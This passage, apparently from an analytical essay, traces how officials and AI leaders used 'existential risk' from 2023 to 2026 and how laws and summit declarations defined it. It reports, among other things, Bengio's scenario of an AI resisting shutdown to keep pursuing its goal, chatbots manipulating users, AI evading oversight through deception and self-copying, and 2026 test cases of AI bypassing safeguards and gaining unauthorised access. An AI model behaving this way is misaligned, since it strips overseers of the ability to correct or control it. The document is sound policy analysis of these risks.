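On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". The signatories included Altman; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind.

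"Extinction" sets the highest possible threshold of severity. It is stricter than Bostrom's definition, and it is the plainer word that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended. The comparison that follows is looser, because most pandemics, and most of the nuclear wars that strategists imagine, would leave survivors. The signatories were comparing how much attention the dangers deserve, but a hurried reader could conclude that AI might do roughly as much damage as a bad pandemic. They also didn't specify a cause, so someone who feared terrorists using chatbots and someone who feared machines acting against human instructions could both sign.

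Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister on AI, distinguished existential risk from other deadly threats more clearly in a television interview in early June. He said that within about two years AI could create threats that would kill "many humans, not all humans", and gave biological weapons and large cyberattacks as near-term dangers. He associated existential risk with the creation of an intelligence greater than our own.

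Clifford and Schmidt had much the same attacks on software and biological attacks in mind, but only Schmidt called them existential. Clifford, a government adviser speaking on television, still described mass-casualty misuse in alarming terms.

### Amodei's three time horizons

Amodei made a similar separation when he testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023, but he sorted AI's risks by how soon they might arrive. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) divided them into three groups. The short-term group covered problems that already existed or soon would, such as bias, invasions of privacy and propaganda. The medium-term group, two or three years away, consisted mainly of people misusing AI for "large-scale destruction", above all with biology. The long-term group concerned systems that act on their own and are hard to control. Its far end was the concern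 that a sufficiently powerful AI could be "a threat to humanity as a whole – referred to as existential risk".

Amodei's use of the phrase is close to the strict sense, because he applied it to a loss of control that would threaten all of humanity. He did not say that the harm would have to be permanent, though it is hard to see what else a threat to humanity as a whole could mean. He did not apply the phrase to biological weapons, which he described as a grave threat to the national security of the United States.

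But Amodei spent most of his time on the biological danger. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised expertise that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI systems could supply that knowledge. They found that existing systems could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei warned of a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them in two or three years, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale attack.

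The extrapolation drew on a rough formula for the power of an AI system: the number of chips that developers use to train it, times the speed of those chips, times the efficiency of the training methods. Amodei estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. Multiplied together, his figures imply yearly growth of between

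2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times.

The lower figure gives a 32-fold increase over two years, and the higher one gives an 8,000-fold increase over three. Growth on this scale makes it reasonable to expect large changes, but it can't show that a system will acquire the particular skills a weapon-maker lacks. The senators had to rely on Anthropic's study for evidence of that, and Amodei only outlined it, offering to brief them more fully in private.

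In his spoken remarks, printed in the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei justified the emphasis on biology by its "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He spent less time on existential risk also because, according to his written testimony, he thought the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but so abstract and distant that policymakers would struggle to address them directly. He suggested it might be best to work on nearer risks that "serve as practice for them". He also mentioned signing the Center for AI Safety's statement, but his paraphrase left out the word "extinction" and called these risks a challenge that "humanity should not neglect".

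Amodei kept the strict meaning of "existential risk" but ranked that danger second as a priority for legislation. The distinction is clear in writing but was harder to follow at the hearing, where the danger he presented as most urgent was not the one he called existential.

### Russell and Bengio on losing control

Two scientists who had signed the extinction statement testified with Amodei. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had been warning about uncontrollable AI since at least 2014, when he wrote a newspaper article with Hawking. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that underlies modern AI.

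Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, wrote that building machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant respect, without knowing how to control them, would bring "potential catastrophic risks to humanity, up to and including human extinction". That wording includes catastrophes short of extinction. But Russell also asked how people could "maintain power, forever" over entities that would become more powerful than they are. The word "forever" adds a condition that Musk and Schmidt had left out, permanence, and a permanent loss of power could meet Bostrom's definition without extinction.

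Russell traced the difficulty to badly specified objectives. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. Russell thought that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, might be worse in one respect, because nobody has chosen their objectives or knows what they are. Developers train them to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to get rich or to find a spouse, so the models may acquire similar aims. He gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot that spent pages urging a journalist to leave his wife. Russell did not think language models would reach human-level generality on their own, and called them one piece of a puzzle with other pieces still missing.

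He treated biological weapons separately, among the risks of existing systems. He cited an exercise at MIT in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, all within an hour. The danger described in the passage he quoted was "mass death", not extinction. The exercise is weak evidence that chatbots add to the danger, because it didn't compare their help with what the students could have found by ordinary searching.

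Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, sorted the dangers by cause: people using AI as a weapon, AI tools doing unintended harm (such as a loan program biased against people of colour), and people losing control of an AI. He described loss of control as beginning when someone gives a system a goal that includes or implies keeping itself running. The system infers that it can't achieve the goal if it is turned off, which brings it into conflict with anyone who tries to turn it off.

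Bengio compared rewriting an AI system's goal to drafting a contract. No one can foresee every circumstance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording while defeating its purpose, and lawyers tend to close a loophole only after someone has used it. If the system is cleverer than its developers, each loophole it uses might cause "potentially major or irreparable harm", and the developers might have only a few chances to learn.

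Bengio, who mostly used the word "catastrophic", said AI could "significantly disempower humanity". Disempowerment would meet the strict definition only if it lasted. He probably thought it could, since elsewhere in his testimony he described the future of all of humanity as being at stake. In his spoken remarks, he gave a stronger version of Altman's answer from May, with "terribly wrong" in place of "quite wrong".

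Bengio's examples also show why misuse and loss of control are hard to separate. As an example of deliberate misuse, he imagined a system that orders DNA online and hires people, who may not realise what they are doing, to help assemble a lethal pathogen. A criminal would start the system, but the system would do much of the planning. Later he asked whether a superhuman AI could design such a weapon by itself.

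### How listeners joined the dangers together

Blumenthal opened the July hearing with the fears he had heard from people in Connecticut and around the country. He said they were gripped by the image of a device out of control, perhaps creating "pandemic-grade viruses" through malice or by mistake. He told the witnesses that their testimony reinforced these fears, including "potentially even human extinction: an existential threat". The official reporter supplied the colon, but Blumenthal was plainly using "human extinction" and "existential threat" to mean the same thing.

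Soon afterwards he added that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". In May he had suggested that Altman was referring to job losses when describing a threat to humanity's existence. By July his usage had moved towards the strict sense on this small point, because he now listed job losses as a separate danger, though still as potentially one of the worst.

Later in the hearing, Blumenthal merged superhuman AI with the misuse of much less capable systems, which the witnesses had kept apart. He said that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and that all of the witnesses had described it in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. This was partly right, since Bengio had raised the possibility of a superhuman AI designing weapons. But Amodei's forecast of two to three years was about people misusing the less capable systems. Blumenthal went on to imagine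 an AI that decides for itself to create a pandemic virus, to keep Joe Biden from another term as president, or to poison Washington's water supply. In all three cases the AI acts on its own decision, but the harm ranges from something that might conceivably threaten humanity to an attack on one city.

The witnesses implicitly restored the distinction between near-term and longer-term risks. Amodei repeated that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that truly autonomous systems would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said that superhuman AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away.

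People who summarised the hearing had the same difficulty. Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, combined Amodei's long-term "risks to humanity" with his point about biological weapons, using the weapons as the example of the risks. The Washington Times (2023) kept the two apart and reported that the spread of knowledge about bioweapons might come sooner than the existential risk. But it also reported Amodei as saying that humanity "faces an existential risk", when he had described a concern about what a powerful AI could do without safeguards. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the discussion of "existential risks" and then introduced its quotations as being about "global security risks".

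The three summaries show that the phrase could widen without anyone deciding to redefine it. Akin Gump's version could have arisen simply because space was short and a witness named one danger, then gave details of another. Three summaries can't show how most people understood the hearing.

### The "doomsday" forum

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues devoted one of their AI Insight Forums, a series of private discussions with invited experts, to the subject. They titled it "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". "Doomsday" is a cruder word than "existential", but harder to apply to a layoff or a data breach.

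Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares ran in 2015, took the title literally. His *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) set out to explain why people should expect "to lose control of the future" to very capable general AI systems. Amodei had told the July hearing that AI might threaten humanity if nobody provided safeguards, whereas Bourgon treated losing control as the likely result and asked what it would take to prevent it. He also told the forum that upcoming AI systems were different enough that policymakers could not rely on the methods of the previous fifty years.

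His wording matches the strict sense in both scope and duration, because losing the future means losing it for everyone and permanently. Of the people described here, he and Russell came closest to the part of Bostrom's definition that goes beyond extinction.

The scientists from July also submitted statements. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, drew partly on his earlier testimony. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, began with the speed of progress, recalling that in 2019 the most advanced language model could not reliably count to ten. Because a forum about doomsday was bound to attract people who took it seriously, their presence is weak evidence of how executives in general were using the phrase. It does show that Congress was still hearing concerns about existential risk in the strict sense at the end of 2023, a month after Vice President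 Kamala Harris had argued in London for a much broader use of "existential".

### What they asked for

The speakers disagreed more about how severe a harm must be to count as an existential risk than about what governments should do. The table gives each speaker's minimum severity, as far as it can be inferred from their words. All the entries date from 2023, so they can't show whether anyone's usage changed in 2024.

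| Speaker | Least harm implied | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 16 May | "Significant harm to the world" | Many possible causes | A licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits |
| Schmidt, 24 May | Very many people harmed or killed | "Evil people" using software flaws or new biology | Readiness to prevent misuse |
| Signatories of the extinction statement, 30 May | Extinction | Not stated | Making the risk a global priority |
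| Clifford, June | More than "many" deaths | An intelligence greater than our own | High priority for governments; ways to control AI |
| Amodei, 25 July | A threat to humanity as a whole | AI that people struggle to control | Mandatory tests with misuse first, secure supply chains, and research on measurement |
| Russell, 25 July | Catastrophe, "up to and including human extinction" | Loss of control | A regulator, a kill switch and removal of unsafe systems from the market |
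| Bengio, 25 July | Humanity disempowered | Loss of control, with misuse as a separate danger | Licences, a treaty, safety research and defences against rogue AI |
| Bourgon, 6 December | Humanity loses control of the future | Very capable general AI | First policy steps towards stronger protection |

Altman, Amodei, Russell and Bengio all wanted someone outside the companies to test powerful systems before release. The same set of tests can serve people with very different fears. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under the strictest rules, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He had earlier suggested self-copying to Kennedy. Amodei told the senators that tests for one danger could become a basis for tests of many others. He ranked national security misuse first, but also wanted the tests to measure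 whether systems could escape control.

Altman did not think existing models needed a licence. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for when artificial general intelligence approached, which might take a long time. That answer fits the fear he expressed in 2015 much better than it fits concerns about GPT-4 or the job market. It is further evidence that his vague "significant harm" included something worse than he described.

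The severity floor matters much more for remedies that take effect after the damage. In May, Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Lawsuits can deter companies from harming particular customers, and might help with a disaster that leaves victims and courts in place. A right to sue is therefore one sensible response if "existential risk" means harm to many people, but if the phrase means human extinction, the threat of a lawsuit could help only by making companies more careful beforehand.

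Russell's proposal to recall unsafe systems has the same weakness. He wanted regulators to take a system off the market for anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build a biological weapon, and to keep it off until the company could show that it would not happen again. The two offences are vastly unequal, but Russell argued that a company facing the loss of its business over a defamation would have a strong reason to find out how its system works, and companies need that understanding to keep control of more powerful machines. He estimated that companies trying to build general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, far more than any government agency could match, so he wanted rules that would push them to spend their own money on safety.

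The plan depends on systems failing in small ways before they fail in large ones. Amodei predicted that testers would at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, pass a system that later proved unsafe, and he wanted a way to withdraw it. Aviation became safer this way, and both he and Blumenthal compared AI with aircraft. The approach is sound for accidents that people survive and can investigate. Bengio also supported recalls and incident reports, but he doubted that regulation would be enough. He told the subcommittee that the right rules might make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, without giving the calculation, and that some people would ignore the rules anyway. He therefore wanted several secure laboratories, in different democracies, to prepare defences in advance.

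## What did heads of government say, and what did the AI summits sign?

In 2023 several leaders spoke of extinction or existential threats from AI, but neither word appears in the declaration governments agreed at Bletchley Park that November, or in the statement ministers agreed in Seoul six months later. The governments used milder terms for the harm, such as "catastrophic" and "severe". They also gave deliberate misuse and failures of control roughly equal space, which few of the speeches did.

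### Sunak and von der Leyen before the summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. According to a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Eric Schmidt gave his loose definition of existential risk to a different audience in London on the same day.

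The statement does not specify whose existence was in danger. Its list seems to run from lesser dangers to greater ones, and existential threats come after national security, so the phrase presumably referred to something worse than a danger to one state. That reading fits the strict sense, but it would also cover a very deadly pandemic. The statement does not mention terrorism, cyberattacks or loss of control.

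In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's full sentence about extinction. She introduced it as a warning about "very real threats" but, like its signatories, did not say how AI might cause extinction. She came closest when she said that AI was accessible, adaptable to civilian and military uses, and moving faster than its developers had expected. She then urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, a measure that does not obviously address the risk of extinction.

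Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims bold but unsubstantiated. They give this speech as their first example of catastrophic thinking that has begun to shape policy. She did repeat the warning word for word, but the speech is weaker evidence that the warning changed what she did, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before anyone signed the statement. The quotation may only have added urgency to existing plans.

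Sunak was much more specific on 26 October, when he spoke at the Royal Society in London on the day his government published its own analysis of AI's risks. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) first warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He then said that terrorists might use it to spread destruction on a greater scale, and that criminals might use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Last, he said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind sometimes called superintelligence.

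Immediately afterwards Sunak quoted the extinction statement, introducing it with "Indeed". He thereby gave the statement a cause that its signatories had left out, and kept extinction separate from terrorism and cyberattacks. Matt Clifford, his adviser, had made much the same distinction on television in June. Sunak stayed closer to the strict sense of "existential" than many people who used the word, though he never used it in the speech.

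He also told listeners that they did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. Even so, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported complaints from experts that he paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that AI was already causing. They had a point, since he mentioned bias only in passing, as one of the things a new government institute would study. Six days later, Kamala Harris built a speech around the same complaint.

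### Harris's London speech

Harris, then the US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the White House transcript, she used "existential" six times within a few sentences, and its meaning changed as she went.

She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks larger than any yet seen and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said that people often call such dangers the "existential threats of AI" because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity".

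The reason Harris gave for the name matches the strict sense, but her examples do not match it without further argument. Ten million deaths would be about one person in every 800 now alive, a horrifying toll but one humanity could recover from. Harris said "of course" and moved on, so listeners had to supply the step from there to the end of humanity, such as the unrecoverable collapse that Beckstead considered in 2015. A listener new to the term could have learned the researchers' definition from her reason or something close to Schmidt's from her examples.

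Both examples are attacks in which people use AI as a tool, and she did not mention loss of control in the speech. The omission is notable because she was describing what people "often" call existential. Amodei in July and Sunak the week before had both put loss of control at the extreme end of their lists and discussed weapons separately.

Harris then turned to threats that were already doing harm and that, "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples, asking of each whether it was not existential for the person or thing affected.

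| Harris's example | Whose existence | Harm she described | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks of unprecedented scale | Humanity | None beyond the scale | Misuse |
| Bioweapons designed with AI | Humanity | Danger to the lives of millions | Misuse |
| An older man loses his health plan | One man | Loss of health cover | A faulty algorithm |
| An abusive partner threatens a woman with fake explicit photographs | One woman | Threats and fear | Misuse |
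| A young father goes to prison for something he did not do | A family | Wrongful imprisonment | Biased facial recognition |
| Disinformation floods the world | Democracy | People can't tell fact from fiction | Misuse, at least in part |

Harris stretched the term in two ways. In the cyberattack and bioweapon examples, she applied it to harm that still endangers humanity but falls well short of killing everyone. In the other four, she changed what is under threat from the existence of humanity to that of one person, a family or a system of government.

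Harris's example of the man and his health plan belongs in the row for personal risks on Bostrom's 2002 grid. Harm in that row can still be terminal, since a man who loses treatment for a serious illness may die, which is as final for him as extinction would be for the species. But the example also fits a man who wins his cover back on appeal within a month. Harris also used the verb "feel", and only the person affected can judge whether an event feels existential. Whether an event threatens humanity's existence is a question of fact, however hard to answer.

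Harris's disinformation example is harder to classify. She spoke of "people around the world", so the scope could be global. If democracy disappeared everywhere and could never return, the result might be the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Harris did not describe anything permanent, but unlike her examples about individuals, this one could be developed into an existential risk in the strict sense.

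Her conclusion was more careful than her questions, which had blurred the distinction between threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities and institutions. She listed the two separately and proposed that the definition of AI *safety* should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". This proposal did not depend on the word "existential", since a government can reasonably treat faulty insurance software as a safety problem simply because it is hurting people now.

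Two Democrats in Congress, Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey, welcomed the speech the same day. In a joint statement, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023), they praised Harris for "adopting an inclusive definition of AI safety" and for defending civil and privacy rights. They had written to her the day before to urge the administration to keep promoting civil rights in its AI policy. Their statement did not repeat the word "existential", so these two supporters, at least, seem to have valued her position on the scope of policy more than her wording.

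In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, an article in the British magazine the *Spectator*, Angus Colwell called the speech "14 minutes of waffle". He objected that people lose their health cover, go to prison wrongly and believe false news without AI. This argument is weak, because people also attacked computers and made biological weapons before AI, and in every case the question is how much AI adds. His stronger complaint was that not everything is about civil rights, and that sometimes the issue is that a badly programmed technology might kill everyone. He thought Harris had acknowledged this danger but "not explicitly". In fact she had explicitly mentioned the existence of humanity, though it is easy to see how he missed it when her examples were so much smaller.

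Other critics objected more to the timing of Harris's call than to its vocabulary. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) reported that some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak's summit. Sachin Dev Duggal, who founded a London AI company, said this undermined "the core focus here". British officials denied any concern and said they wanted more voices in the debate, though one source in the technology department said they would prefer guests not to leave early.

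### The Bletchley Declaration

Also on 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text at the summit. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". Its gravest sentence refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced AI models.

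The governments did not define "catastrophic", set a minimum number of deaths or require the harm to be permanent. Extinction would qualify, and so might a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals. This vagueness differs from Harris's because the governments avoided "existential", which has an established strict meaning, while she applied it to smaller harms.

The governments were clearer about causes. They wrote that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", which they connected with whether AI does what people intend. A later passage again mentions both causes, encouraging developers to be open about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control". The declaration doesn't rank either cause above the other. But "issues of control" is a mild phrase that could describe a system nobody can switch off or a chatbot that ignores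 an instruction. The governments also said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Strictly, that sentence covers both causes, but readers tend to associate those fields with human attackers, so some probably took the declaration to be mainly about misuse.

The declaration also includes most of what Harris wanted. An early paragraph deals with AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and lists fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias among the issues that governments need to address. The signatories called all of these issues "critically important" but none of them existential. Harris, speaking the same day, used the word more broadly to argue for covering a wide range of harms.

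Sunak made the agreement sound stronger when he closed the summit the next day. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) describes a range of risks, from bias and misinformation, through "misuse by bad actors", to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". Sunak then said that every country present had signed the first international statement about the nature of all those risks. The declaration does cover all three, but it doesn't place them on a scale or refer to a complete loss of control. His summary is closer to his own October speech than to the declaration.

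The wording was most likely milder because so many governments had to accept it. Sunak had said in October that countries had no shared understanding of the risks, and had acknowledged that some experts thought loss of control would never happen. A government that agreed with those experts could still sign a sentence about catastrophic harm.

### The Seoul texts

The title of the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, no longer contained the word "safety". Leaders met on 21 May and adopted the Seoul Declaration. In the copy published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, they set three aims (AI safety, innovation and inclusivity) and take note of safety commitments by companies. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders representing ten countries and the European Union called safety "a key element"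 of responsible innovation.

The detail about risk is in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the following day. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not among them. The ministers wrote about "severe risks", a weaker term than the one used at Bletchley, and the statement does not contain "existential", "extinction" or even "catastrophic".

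They described the dangers much more precisely. One paragraph concerns AI that could meaningfully help "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, make or use chemical or biological weapons. The next concerns AI that could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers called both risks "severe". They also wrote of preventing "misuse or misalignment", the terms researchers use, whereas the Bletchley signatories had written of "issues of control".

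In the paragraph on weapons, the ministers asked what a system has the *capability* to do, while in the one on oversight they asked about its "capability or propensity", where propensity means what it tends to do. A system can be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist without any tendency to cause harm on its own, but a system that evades its operators must have both the ability and some tendency to use it, so testers need to look for both.

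The ministers deliberately left the minimum severity undecided. They committed to identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody acted to reduce them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They expected to base those thresholds partly on what a model can do, whereas Bostrom and Greaves defined existential catastrophe by what happens to humanity. Capability thresholds are more practical for a regulator, who can test a model before release but can't observe a catastrophe in advance. Such thresholds also allow ministers to agree on a test without first agreeing on whether a failure would kill thousands of people or everyone.

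The ministers begin the statement's section on safety by calling it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Harris had used almost the same phrase in London, and the United States signed the statement, but the phrase is ordinary enough that others could have arrived at it independently. If the ministers did take it from her, they adopted her conclusion but left out "existential", the word she had used to argue for it.

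The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, opens with bullet points that give biological and chemical weapons as the example of a severe risk and do not mention AI that evades oversight. A year earlier, the law firm Akin Gump had used the same example to illustrate Amodei's testimony. Both choices may be innocent, since a biological weapon is easy to picture and "autonomous replication and adaptation" needs explaining.

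### "Human control" in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 a number of leaders were speaking less about how bad the outcome might be and more about who would be in charge. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories included von der Leyen and the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Singapore, but nobody from the United States, China or Britain. They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Three years after quoting a warning about extinction, von der Leyen signed a text that described the danger as "serious risks to safety and security".

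The signatories used milder wording but cited more concrete evidence. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

Six governments and a group of companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a further declaration on 9 November. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised common methods for evaluating the most advanced models. They wanted particular attention to "dangerous misuse", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss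 of control". The Bletchley declaration also paired misuse with control, but its phrase "issues of control" was much milder.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, went further on 30 November in evidence to a committee of senior members of Parliament. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes his core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". His first proposed guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. His last guardrail includes keeping AI away from "bad actors".

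In 2023 Sunak began with weapons and criminals and ended with loss of control, as the least likely case. Burnham reversed that order, beginning with loss of control and turning to misuse later, even though he had a recent example. A cyberattack had just hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and he told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools.

Burnham did not use the word "existential" in the government's account, and he was vague about how severe the harm might be. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his fear that AI could become "a technology that creates significant harm", nearly the same words Altman used to describe his worst fear to the Senate in 2023. Burnham drew on advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to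 oversee them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham's principle includes the word "always", so people would break it even if they lost control of an AI system for only an afternoon and then shut it down, which would be far from an existential catastrophe. A permanent loss of control might well meet Bostrom's definition. The principle therefore covers much more than existential risk in the strict sense, but it focuses on the cause that Hawking, Altman and Bengio had associated with the worst outcomes.

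US President Donald Trump rejected the idea of international guardrails. In September he posted that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He met Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House that month. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi pressed for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. According to Alina Maria Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), the Chinese government's account of the meeting used that phrase and included an offer to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

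The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In 2023, Sunak had used "super intelligence" only for AI that humanity might lose control of. As a name for the whole technology, the term no longer distinguishes that extreme case.

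The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview about the talks that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

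Bessent's version of human control is much narrower than Burnham's. An officer who has to approve every strike controls a weapon, and that may prevent a machine from starting a battle by mistake. Burnham worried about AI systems that design their own successors. An army could keep an officer in charge of every weapon while a laboratory in the same country lost control of a self-improving system.

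## How did official reports and laws define it?

In December 2022 Congress put a definition of existential risk into American law. It covers only human extinction, while executives and leaders often used the phrase more broadly over the next two years. Other official authors also tended to keep "existential" for extinction or for losing control of AI, though some used related words such as "catastrophic" for far smaller disasters. They disagreed most about whether misalignment called for any action yet.

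### The American law of 2022

Under the U.S. Code, an existential risk is the possibility of an outcome that would wipe out humanity. Congress passed this definition in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act, which included a revised version of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced the original bill that June, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted the government to assess dangers to civilisation and plan for them.

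The Act's definition leaves out half of Bostrom's, the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under the Act, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would not be an existential risk as long as its subjects survived, and neither would AI systems that took over permanently but kept people alive. In 2023, Russell and Bourgon warned Congress about losing power permanently, which the Act's definition covers only if it leads to human extinction.

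Congress limited "existential risk" to human extinction, keeping a term that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had called jargon. This definition is easier for an agency to use than one that includes the loss of humanity's "potential". Officials can agree on what extinction would mean, but to forecast a loss of potential they would first have to decide what a good future looks like.

The outcomes that Congress excluded from "existential risk" can still fall under the Act's second term, "global catastrophic risk", which covers events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. A permanent dictatorship would probably qualify, and so would a war from which the world took thirty years to recover. The Act therefore has no separate term for a loss that people survive but can never reverse.

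Congress also defined a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", far more broadly than the other two. The official text of the U.S. Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, shows that the broad wording came late.

| Term | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Bill as reported by committee, 13 December 2022 | Law, 23 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | Same as the reported bill |
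| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" | Unchanged | "Destroy" removed |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation "at the global scale", or lead to human extinction | Unchanged | Threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

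In the reported bill, a threat had to endanger civilisation worldwide or humanity's survival. In the law, the failure of critical infrastructure alone is enough, because Congress joined the two kinds of harm with "or" and dropped the requirement that the harm be global. American law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States. Under a literal reading, a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a month would be a "global catastrophic and existential threat", even if no other country lost power. The final version of this third definition also omits extinction, although the term still includes "existential".

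The Senate committee's explanatory report accompanied the earlier wording, so it can't explain the change. The most likely explanation is that the bill always had a second purpose, emergency planning. Its sponsors wanted a strategy for keeping the population fed, sheltered and safe on the assumption that transport, communications, energy, health care, water and finance had all been disrupted. Someone writing that kind of plan would naturally measure a disaster by the damage to infrastructure. Congress probably did not intend to widen the meaning of "existential", since it kept the strict definition two paragraphs earlier in the same section. But a reader who quoted only the later paragraph could cite the statute for a very wide sense of the word.

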